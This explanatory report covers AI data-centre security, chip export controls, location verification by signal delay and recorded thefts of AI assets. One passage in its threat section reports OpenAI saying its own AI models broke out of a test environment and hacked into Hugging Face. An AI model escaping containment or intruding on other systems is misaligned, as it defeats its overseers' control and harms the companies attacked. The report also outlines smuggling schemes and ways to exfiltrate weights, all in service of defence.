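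Harmful combinations of approved operations are harder to prevent. One might copy data and another might send out results, and a hostile host could run them in an order that leaks weights. The chip could enforce an approved sequence, as Ascend-CC does. Or engineers could merge many operations into one large program and verify that it leaks nothing. This wouldn't need the manufacturer's help, but would be more work for the AI developer. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether either method would be practical for training and research.

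They also do not know whether suitable accelerators will be available by 2028 or 2029, so they want AI companies to approach chip designers early. Other specialists also consider such features important. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on the views of more than 20 specialists and leaders from industry, government and civil society, ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among measures for AI security and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security services to AI companies.

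### When a company could relax its physical controls

In a convincing test, an independent team would receive a complete production system, including the CPUs and network links, and could open it while it was running. The team would have the people, time and budget that RAND assigns to the kind of attacker the site needs to stop. The system would pass only if the team could not recover weights, customers' data or keys, or forge an attestation report. The manufacturers would also have to accept responsibility for protecting against physical attacks, so that they would repair or replace the product if someone later found a successful attack.

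Current servers with Intel or AMD processors would fail such a test, since researchers have already attacked them successfully with less than $1,000 of equipment. Even a good result would apply only to the tested generation of hardware. It would also give little assurance at SL5, where the attacker may know methods that no outside team has discovered.

Until a system passes, confidential computing is better used to limit what remote administrators can see. An operator could let engineers restart servers and replace ordinary software without giving them access to weights, provided it fixes new flaws quickly. The operator should still escort visitors and control who opens a server.

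If a system did pass at the level a company needs, the company could reasonably stop escorting every repair technician and worry less about the landlord's staff. It would still need guards and inventories, because an accelerator is worth stealing even if thieves can't read the data on it, and anyone who reaches the power cables can stop the workload.

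## The case for tracking chips and vetting those who use them

Encryption inside an AI chip doesn't stop anyone from stealing the chip, and a company barred from buying AI chips may still be able to rent them. Supporters of chip tracking therefore treat the chips as controlled goods, whatever software they run. They want to know where each chip is, who owns it and who is using it, from manufacture to destruction.

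This approach also treats the data centre's owner as a possible suspect. Guards, shielded rooms and encryption help an owner keep out thieves and spies, but an owner can also break export law by selling chips to a banned buyer or renting them to a banned customer. A government that wants to stop this can't rely on the owner's records alone.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale" to its foremost enemy. US policy is less absolute, and since January 2026 the government has been willing to consider sales to China of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia accelerator.

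### From the factory to the shredder

Most accelerators cross several borders before they are used. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, South Korean companies supply much of the high-bandwidth memory, and contractors in several countries build the servers. A ban on foreign-made components would therefore exclude nearly every accelerator on the market. An operator can instead ask for a list of each server's main parts and firmware and where they came from, then inspect most closely the parts that could give an attacker control, such as the baseboard management controller.

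The equipment around the servers needs the same attention. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's advice to developers, warns that foreign adversaries could manipulate the control systems data centres depend on. It recommends precautions at every stage of a project, since replacing a cooling controller, for example, is much easier before the site opens.

When a shipment arrives, the operator can check the serial number printed on each part, and the identity that the chip signs with its factory key, against the manufacturer's packing list. Smugglers and counterfeiters can replace a label much more easily than a key. Staff can then check the seals and firmware, and X-ray a sample of circuit boards to compare them with a board known to be genuine. Running the accelerators at full load for a day or more exposes many of the weak ones. None of these tests would reliably reveal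 a malicious change to the chip's own circuits, so the buyer has to trust the manufacturer and its factories not to have made one.

NIST's catalogue of controls covers some of this work. All three baselines include SR-10, which requires inspection for tampering. Only the high baseline includes SR-9, which requires a wider tamper-protection programme. No baseline includes PE-20, the control on tracking where equipment is and when it moves.

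Once the accelerators are running, an inventory is easy to keep, because software can read each one's identity every few minutes. This doesn't work for spares and broken parts, so someone has to count them by hand. Repairs offer an easy opportunity for theft, because a technician could report a working accelerator as broken and sell it. The operator can catch this by having the repair company confirm the serial number of every part it receives. If the repair company is abroad, sending the part may also count as an export.

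Export law still applies after the first owner sells a chip. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains General Prohibition 10, a broad rule that forbids anyone to buy, sell, store, use, finance or dispose of a controlled item while knowing that someone has violated, or is about to violate, export law in connection with it. An operator that buys used accelerators at a suspiciously low price therefore needs to ask where they came from, even if it never exports anything.

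Owners who want to destroy an accelerator can have two people check its serial number, watch a machine crush the processor and memory, and sign the record. Shredding only the server's disks leaves the accelerator usable. But owners will usually resell an accelerator that still works, so many will have a second or third owner whom the manufacturer may know nothing about.

### How this compares with cryptographic equipment

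Governments already account for encryption devices piece by piece, including many that are unclassified. The system for accelerators is much looser.

| | Government cryptographic equipment | Accelerators in commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Central record | A government office lists each accountable device | The manufacturer knows the first buyer, and later owners keep their own lists |
| Who may hold it | An approved account with a cleared manager | Almost anyone in the United States; some buyers abroad need a licence |
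| Transfer | The recipient signs for it and the central record changes | The two companies keep their sales records |
| Missing item | The holder must report it | Owners have no general duty to tell the government |
| End of life | The holder follows government instructions | The owner chooses, within export law |

A government copying the military system would find it easier to count accelerators, which can be identified electronically, than to track who owns them. Cryptographic equipment circulates within a closed group of agencies and contractors that accept inspection as a condition of their work, but accelerators are ordinary commercial property, which companies lease, resell and use as security for loans. The government would have to require notice of every sale and persuade foreign owners to give it. The register would also be a target for spies and saboteurs, because it would show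 where the world's AI chips are.

### How chips reach China

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* collected evidence of AI chips being diverted to China, contrary to the 2025 claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The New York Times found vendors openly selling banned Nvidia H100 accelerators at a market in Shenzhen. Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case that reportedly involved chips going to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Financial Times found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. At $40,000 each, that would be 25,000 accelerators, enough for a large training cluster.

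These are journalists' findings and criminal charges, but there has also been a conviction. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 accelerators that they exported or tried to export. The total amount of smuggling is uncertain because successful smugglers leave few public records.

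Erich Grunewald of the think tank IAPS described a typical scheme to Transformer. A shell company or distributor legally imports chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

Many of these chips never enter the data centre named in the paperwork, so better physical security there wouldn't keep them out of China. Exporters need to find out whether the data centre exists and has enough electricity to run the chips ordered for it, and someone has to check later that the chips are still there.

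### Export rules that reach inside the data centre

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, made its most ambitious attempt to control AI exports in January 2025. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the controls on advanced chips and added one on the weights of some closed models. The law firm Morgan Lewis compares it to a worldwide rationing system, in which US cloud companies and certain allies could obtain far more computing power than other countries.

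Data-centre operators could apply for approval as validated end users. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US regulations, still listed the conditions in August 2026. An operator needed a record of meeting established standards for physical, computer and staff security at large data centres, or a credible plan to meet them. It also had to show respect for human rights and have no ties to the military or intelligence services of certain countries. These conditions would have made good security, or apparently just a credible plan for it, a requirement for buying chips in bulk.

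BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and never did. It formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, including the control on model weights. Some of the rule's ideas survived in individual deals. Morgan Lewis notes that when the government authorised exports to certain Middle Eastern countries, it promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" in the licences.

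The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) set conditions for selling accelerators to China. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips below two limits, one on memory speed and the other a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800.

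The exporter has to collect much of the required information from the Chinese data centre:

- how it checks its customers, and how it keeps military users and other banned parties from logging in remotely
- which remote customers it expects from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or from companies with headquarters or parents there
- a commitment not to pass on model weights trained on the chips to users missing from the licence, unless BIS agrees
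- a description of its physical security

BIS sets no minimum for physical security, so the same description could satisfy one official and not another. Every shipment must also go through an independent American laboratory, which confirms that the chips are no faster than the licence allows and may test a sample to do so. The laboratory does not have to look for hidden changes, so a buyer couldn't treat the result as a tamper check.

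These conditions apply to chips exported to China. For sales elsewhere, BIS guidance of May 2026 confirmed that a subsidiary of a Chinese company also needs a licence, wherever it operates, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But the subsidiary could still rent the same chips from someone else, because BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

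### The rule on remote use

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that exception on 19 November 2026. A company now needs a licence to send advanced accelerators to a data centre if it knows the site will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. Those companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

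"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s would reach that figure and need roughly a megawatt of power. Linked data centres count as one if they share work and data as a unified whole. For example, a Malaysian operator might rent a Chinese company 500 H200s at each of two sites. Each site would provide 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but if the sites were linked in this way, the total would be 15.8 million and the rule would apply.

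The rule also applies when the use of a chip changes. If the Malaysian operator bought its accelerators for local banks and later rents them to the Chinese company, it needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing access to future exports. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, because it considers them less of a threat.

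BIS separately requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Subsidiaries of American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

A Chinese developer could still rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model this way, because training needs fast links between chips, but it could run finished models for customers at all ten sites. The rule is therefore likely to hinder frontier training more than the use of finished models. Public comments are open until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be important topics.

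### What an operator has to check and record

An operator can break these rules without being certain that a customer is Chinese. US export law counts "reason to know" and awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge. Morgan Lewis reports that in July 2025 one exporter agreed to pay $140 million in the first settlement BIS based on this wider definition. An operator can't rely on a customer's signed promise if other facts contradict it.

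BIS published a list of warning signs in May 2025. They include a customer that won't identify its parent company, an unknown installation address, and a data centre that can't confirm it has the power and cooling for the chips it has ordered. Another is a cloud company that can't say whether its users have headquarters in China. BIS also advised exporters to look more closely at any site able to run at least 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips.

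The rules leave much of the method to the operator. A workable system could look like this:

| Event | What to check | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Buying accelerators | Whether the purchase needs a licence; where a reseller obtained them | Serial numbers, licence and installation address |
| Accepting a customer | Its ultimate parent, and any Chinese ownership or control; whether it resells computing power | Ownership documents and the reason for accepting it |
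| Allocating capacity | Total TPP going to companies the rule covers, across linked sites | Type and number of accelerators each customer used, with dates |
| Change of owner or use | The same questions as for a new customer | What changed, and who approved it |
| Sale, repair or disposal | The next holder and destination | Signed transfer or witnessed destruction |

US export rules generally require companies to keep their records for five years. Most of this work is ordinary bookkeeping, but tracing a customer's ownership is harder. A Chinese developer can rent computing power through a Singaporean start-up that rents through a reseller, and each company may know only the next one in the chain. Chinese law can also prevent a customer from signing a contract that accepts US export controls. Morgan Lewis suggests that the two sides instead promise to share accurate information, though this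 adds uncertainty to the contract.

Confidential computing doesn't interfere with most of these checks, because the operator can count the accelerators a customer rents without seeing what runs on them. But the exemption for recommender systems depends on what the customer uses the accelerators for, so an operator that can't see inside the workload would have to rely on the customer's word and on indirect evidence.

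### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification tests whether a chip is at its recorded location. Satellite navigation works badly for this because its signals don't reach the inside of a data centre and are easy to fake. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message.

A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its factory key and returns it. The signature proves which chip answered, and the fresh number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The landmark measures the round-trip time.

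Light in ordinary optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A 10-millisecond round trip allows at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Congested networks, indirect cable routes and slow signing by the chip all add delay, which makes the chip look further away than it is. Its owner can add delay too, but can't remove the time light needs for the journey.

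A well-funded smuggler might use a radio link or hollow-core fibre, which carry signals at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a careful inspector would use that speed as the limit.

| Round trip | Furthest distance by ordinary fibre | Furthest distance at the full speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 3 ms | 300 km | 450 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

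The method works well in Malaysia's Johor state, a data-centre hub across the water from Singapore. A chip there could respond to a landmark server in Singapore in about 2 milliseconds. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a response from a chip in China would take at least 13 milliseconds, even if the signals travelled at the speed of light.

Using response times to check a chip's location works less well near the Chinese border. A chip that responds to a landmark server in Hanoi within 10 milliseconds could be in Hanoi or in Guangzhou, about 800 kilometres away. To rule out Nanning, a Chinese city about 330 kilometres from Hanoi, the chip would have to respond within about 2 milliseconds. A second landmark can narrow the area, but only if the chip responds to it quickly too.

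A slow answer proves very little, since a poor connection and a smuggled chip can produce the same delay. A chip that doesn't answer may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or on a network with no outside connection. The most secure sites are meant to be isolated, so their chips couldn't answer a distant landmark server and would need to be inspected in person.

A quick answer also places the chip only within an area, not in a particular building, and doesn't show who owns the chip, who has logged in to it or what it is calculating. A Chinese company could rent every accelerator in a Johor data centre, and each one would pass the test, so the November rule on remote use still depends on customer checks.

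The test also relies on the chip's key staying secret. Anyone who extracted the key could put it on a computer in Johor, which would then respond to the test in place of an accelerator in Shenzhen. Researchers have already obtained signing keys from Intel server processors, so manufacturers can't dismiss this possibility for accelerators.

The cost would be small for such an expensive industry. According to IAPS estimates reported by Transformer, a firmware update would cost less than $1 million, and 100 to 500 landmarks would cost about $25,000 each per year. The landmarks would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Developers have demonstrated the technique on H100s using Google's cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that a full system might not need new landmarks everywhere.

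### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. The original version gave the government 180 days to require location verification for exported chips. It also required exporters to report any chips they learned had been diverted or tampered with.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provision. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require exported accelerators to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism must be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law, so Commerce could not demand technology that doesn't exist by then.

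Under the chip-tracking bill, Commerce could choose data-centre inspections, company statements or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill does not require signal-delay checks. The choice of method matters because a signed statement would do little to stop a shell company that plans to disappear.

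Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, rightly criticises the bill's "periodic" inspections, because an owner who knows the date could move incriminating equipment beforehand or borrow accelerators for the day. Inspectors should come at random or with very little notice, and compare the keys inside the chips with the export records, because anyone can print a new label.

By December 2026, the act was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators released the agreed text of the bill, which included the act, on 8 December, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), which cites the South China Morning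 Post and Bloomberg. As of 9 December, both chambers still had to vote on the bill.

### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, says its staff were more confident in private, and recalls their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about the account, so the only source for the claim is a supporter of the bill. The demonstration on H100s is better evidence that the basic method works, though it doesn't show how well it would work across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners may be trying to defeat it.

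Critics have also called the schedule unrealistic, because major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. James Petrie, a specialist at the Future of Life Institute, replied that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key. IAPS thinks the work could take as little as six months if a firmware update is enough.

A security mechanism can also introduce new weaknesses. The chip or its server has to accept messages from outside, and a mistake in the new firmware could let an attacker in. Nvidia has argued against building "kill switches" or secret access into its chips, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. The US government introduced Clipper, an encryption chip for telephones, in 1993. It kept copies of the keys so that the police could listen to calls. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption but disable the police access. Few people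 bought the phones, and the government gave up the plan.

The comparison is only partly fair. Clipper exposed the content of conversations, whereas a location check reveals an identity and a delay, and needs neither a decryption key nor a way to switch the chip off. Blaze's discovery is still relevant because smugglers, like Clipper's users, have physical control of the hardware and a motive to defeat the government's feature. Designers could reduce the risk to honest owners by making the location firmware small, publishing it for inspection and isolating it from the memory that holds customers' data.

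Foreign customers may object even to a harmless mechanism. The Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips after American politicians proposed tracking them. If other governments became suspicious, they might prefer Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, and the United States would have no control over the chips they used. In 2025, Huawei was far behind in quality and quantity, which limited this risk for the most powerful accelerators, but the risk would grow as Chinese chips improved.

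Supporters can answer that tracking may make exports easier. An official who can confirm that earlier shipments stayed in Malaysia has less reason to refuse the next one. Foreign buyers would find this argument more convincing if the United States promised faster licences to companies whose chips pass the checks. The November 2026 rule includes no such promise. In the five countries with a high risk of diversion, it makes an exception for American-owned companies but not for local ones that can show where their chips are.

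## How capable the attackers are and what has happened so far

Shielded racks and constant escorts are worth their cost only if someone is likely to attack in ways that cheaper safeguards wouldn't stop. Supporters of classified-style facilities believe foreign intelligence services already attack AI companies this way, or soon will. Attackers have carried out several confirmed thefts and break-ins, but most of those with a known method took little skill.

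### Thefts and break-ins at AI companies

The best-documented thief is Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology to a personal cloud account, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and later founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

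According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted the material into a note-taking program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid detection. The indictment also says that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance while Ding was in China. Google found the uploads only in December 2023, after learning that he had presented his own company to investors in Beijing.

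A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In August, a judge threw out part of the verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and upheld that conviction, but found too little evidence that Ding had deliberately worked with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that Ding is appealing. The case therefore shows what one disloyal employee can take, but not what a foreign intelligence service can do. Better monitoring of uploads might have caught him within weeks.

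In early 2023, an outside hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a staff forum. IAPS reports that OpenAI did not notify the authorities because it judged that the hacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government. The public found out more than a year later.

In April 2026, a small group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which Anthropic had released only to selected companies. According to techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), the group guessed the model's online address using information exposed in a breach at Mercor, a company that makes AI training data. One member also had access through contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. The group could use Mythos but did not steal its weights.

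One intrusion had no human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its own AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it investigated with an openly available model on its own machines so that the credentials involved did not leave its systems. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports in August, but OpenAI left some questions unanswered, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

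### Physical attacks

The confirmed physical attacks on commercial data centres came from a state at war. In March 2026, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. In AlterNet's *Ex-Pentagon official warns of national security risks from industry Trump won't regulate*, Rathje, a former US defence official, cites Iran's bombing of data centres in the region and warns that one strike could cripple any government or weapons system that depends on a single site. Guards, vetted staff and soundproof walls can't stop a drone, but an operator can prepare for a strike by keeping a copy of the service running far away.

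Individuals are a lesser threat. In 2021, a Texas man pleaded guilty to planning to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. He had tried to buy explosives from an undercover FBI employee. In 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71*, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had voted for a data centre, leaving a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". The US Department of Homeland Security has warned about anti-technology activists. Fences, cameras and cooperation with the police are reasonable defences against such people, and large commercial sites already have them.

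### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The break-ins at Anthropic and Hugging Face happened later, but neither is a confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights.

Model weights have leaked, however. In 2024, RAND knew of one clear leak of a leading model and a second, debatable one. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online after the company shared it with researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Neither leak required a break-in, because people outside the developers already had legitimate access to copies.

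Some insiders say that states have stolen weights too. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI report that employees of leading laboratories told them of regular thefts by states. They also told TIME that an attacker had stolen intellectual property from a big technology company's AI data centre. They name neither the companies nor the witnesses, so outsiders can't check these accounts.

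The lack of confirmed thefts is some evidence that criminals have not stolen models, but it may be almost no evidence that states have not. A criminal would probably try to sell a stolen model or demand a ransom, and either could expose the theft. A state would have good reason to use the model quietly. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that half of all criminal thefts became public, but only one in ten thefts by states. The chance that five criminal thefts would all stay secret would be about 3 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for five thefts by states.

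The public probably learns of few state attacks. IAPS notes that Chinese state hackers have gone undetected in critical US networks for months or even years. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never been made public. RAND also cites 231 cyber operations by US spy agencies in 2011, which a newspaper revealed two years later.

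Model weights are large, which makes their theft easier to notice, but an attacker could compress them at least sixteenfold with little loss of quality and send them out slowly. If a site doesn't measure its outgoing traffic, the fact that no one there has noticed a theft is weak evidence that none has happened.

### What the experts were asked

With so few confirmed cases, much of the argument rests on expert judgement. The main studies differ in how much an outsider can verify:

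| Study | Whom it consulted | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists | Public examples of most attack methods |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 2026 | 20 experts, half of them at a workshop in May 2025 | The examples and the scoring method |
| IAPS | 21 experts in computer and hardware security | The published reasoning, but not the interviews |
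| Harris and Harris, 2025 | More than 100 specialists, plus a visit to one data centre | Little, because they removed the technical details |

RAND included an attack method in its list of 38 if there was evidence that someone had used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts knew of cases that weren't public. The list is therefore good evidence that these methods exist, but much weaker evidence of how often attackers use them on AI companies.

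The feasibility scores warrant more caution. RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with only basic security, so a high score doesn't mean the method would work against a well-defended laboratory. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about eavesdropping on signals, physical break-ins, tampering with supplies, and what the most capable states can do. Disagreement was greatest over the attacks that would justify the most expensive military measures.

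The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agreed that insiders are a serious risk. For research know-how, they rated human methods, such as bribing an employee or drawing out secrets in conversation, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs. This supports the emphasis that classified facilities place on staff, but not necessarily their physical barriers, because employees can give away an idea at a conference or a party.

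IAPS focuses on neglected attack methods that require a state's resources, including reading signals from hardware, tampering with equipment before delivery, and smuggling weights out through the management network. It chose them partly because responsibility for stopping them is spread over several companies. Its study is a good guide to gaps in current defences, but it can't show which methods spies would try first, and they wouldn't need these methods if they could get in with a stolen password.

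IAPS points out that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. This is evidence of how capable states are, and it means that copying government methods would not guarantee safety.

These studies are not fully independent, so agreement among them should count for less than agreement between separate teams. Asher Brass Gershovich co-wrote the IAPS report and led the 2026 RAND study, and Sella Nevo worked on both RAND studies.

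### The $20,000 attack

Gladstone's original claim about a cheap attack on a data centre is narrower than the version Arnold cites. In November 2024, Harris and Harris toured a site with former special forces soldiers and intelligence professionals. One of the soldiers estimated that a strike on a key component "could be done … for under 20k [dollars]", provided the attacker already had the parts needed. The site's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Harris and Harris value the facility at $2 billion.

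The figure is one experienced person's estimate, and the repair time is another's. Harris and Harris removed the name of the component and the method of attack. This is sensible if the weakness is real, but it prevents independent checking. They don't report testing the attack. The budget also seems to leave out the attacker's training. Still, the long repair time is plausible, because many important parts have waiting lists of several years.

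Harris and Harris also told TIME about an actual attack on a component at a similar site, which would have shut the site down for months if it had succeeded. They again did not name the company.

Even if the estimate is right, it is weak support for a military-grade building. Another of the former soldiers said that "simple and cheap add-ons" could block the cheapest versions of the attack. Spare parts would also shorten repairs. Operators should therefore ask people with this kind of experience to inspect their sites, which costs very little compared with a data centre.

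### How AI helps attackers

AI has made finding software flaws much faster. According to ARI's *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from a US policy group, Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws by April 2026, while AI models a year earlier were finding fewer than 100. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but they still have to install the fixes. An operator that delays an update until a training run ends gives attackers more time to use the flaw.

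This also makes RAND's attacker classes harder to apply, because they are based on an attacker's people, money and time. If AI agents can do the work of skilled hackers, a single criminal could attempt operations that once took a team of ten. The intrusion at Hugging Face shows that AI agents can already break into a real company. A company that chose its security level in 2024 may therefore be less protected than it thinks, even if it faces the same attackers.

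The change makes some expensive measures more valuable than others. Cutting a network off from the internet and removing unnecessary programs both help against a large supply of new software flaws, while stronger walls and thicker doors do not. AI is also less useful to a spy who has to recruit an employee or get into a guarded building.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training a cheaper model on its answers, a method called distillation. According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could look like a busy customer's ordinary use.

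The US government has made similar accusations. In April, White House official Michael Kratsios warned that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six companies of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The six are Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' AI strategy, CyberScoop reported. The advisory also lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory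 names six Chinese AI firms*.

Developers can look for suspicious accounts and close them. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that it is harder to stop a rival from buying records of other people's conversations with the model. Walls and vetted guards can't prevent either method, because the model's answers leave the data centre as part of the service.

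Distillation weakens the case for spending heavily to protect a model that anyone can use. The weights are still worth protecting, because they give a thief the original model rather than the imperfect imitation that distillation usually produces. The case for a highly secure facility is much stronger for a model the company keeps to itself, since outsiders can't query it and would have to break in or recruit an insider.

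### What disclosure would settle

Governments probably know more about attacks on AI companies than the companies do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack the classified threat intelligence available to governments. No rule in force requires developers to disclose that their models have escaped containment. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed such an escape, according to the Californian broadcaster KQED, but the others' silence doesn't show that their models stayed contained. No US federal agency is responsible for analysing new threats to data centres or leading the response to an attack on them, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026).

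IAPS wants companies and governments to share information about incidents and near misses. To settle whether military-grade security is worth its cost, these reports would need to include how the attacker got in, how long the attack went unnoticed, what the attacker took and, if known, who was responsible. Governments could publish yearly totals without naming the victims or revealing how they caught the attackers. If nearly all the serious cases began with stolen passwords, careless contractors or unpatched software, companies should spend their money on fixing those problems first. Several confirmed cases of altered hardware or of spies picking up signals through walls would be a strong argument for building to the classified standard.

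Reports can't include thefts nobody has noticed. Companies could estimate how many they miss by hiring teams to try to smuggle out large dummy files, then publish how many attempts their staff caught. A government-supervised team could also test Gladstone's claim by inspecting several sites for the weak component and publishing how many had fixed it.

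## Whether AI assets can be graded and whether one chip can serve several grades

A company that can't afford to protect everything against a foreign intelligence service has to decide which assets need that much protection. Governments mark each document with a level of secrecy and keep it apart from documents at other levels. The text doesn't change afterwards, so the marking usually stays correct for years.

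Some AI assets resemble documents in this respect, but others don't:

| Asset | Marking it | Carrying it off | What can upset the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Easy: a few large files in known places | Hard: terabytes of data | The model turns out to have more dangerous abilities |
| Checkpoints | Easy, but there are many | Hard | Later checkpoints are more capable than earlier ones |
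| Training data | Harder: many sources with different restrictions | Hard in bulk, easy in extracts | Harmless records reveal a secret when someone combines them |
| Code | Fairly easy: it sits in shared repositories | Easy | One short file contains a valuable idea |
| Research ideas | Hard: they are in code, documents and people's heads | Very easy: a conversation is enough | Someone else publishes the idea |
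| Logs | Easy | Moderately easy | Customers type their own secrets into their questions |
| Answers | Impractical: there are too many | They leave the building as part of the service | A rival collects enough of them to train an imitation |

### Weights and research ideas

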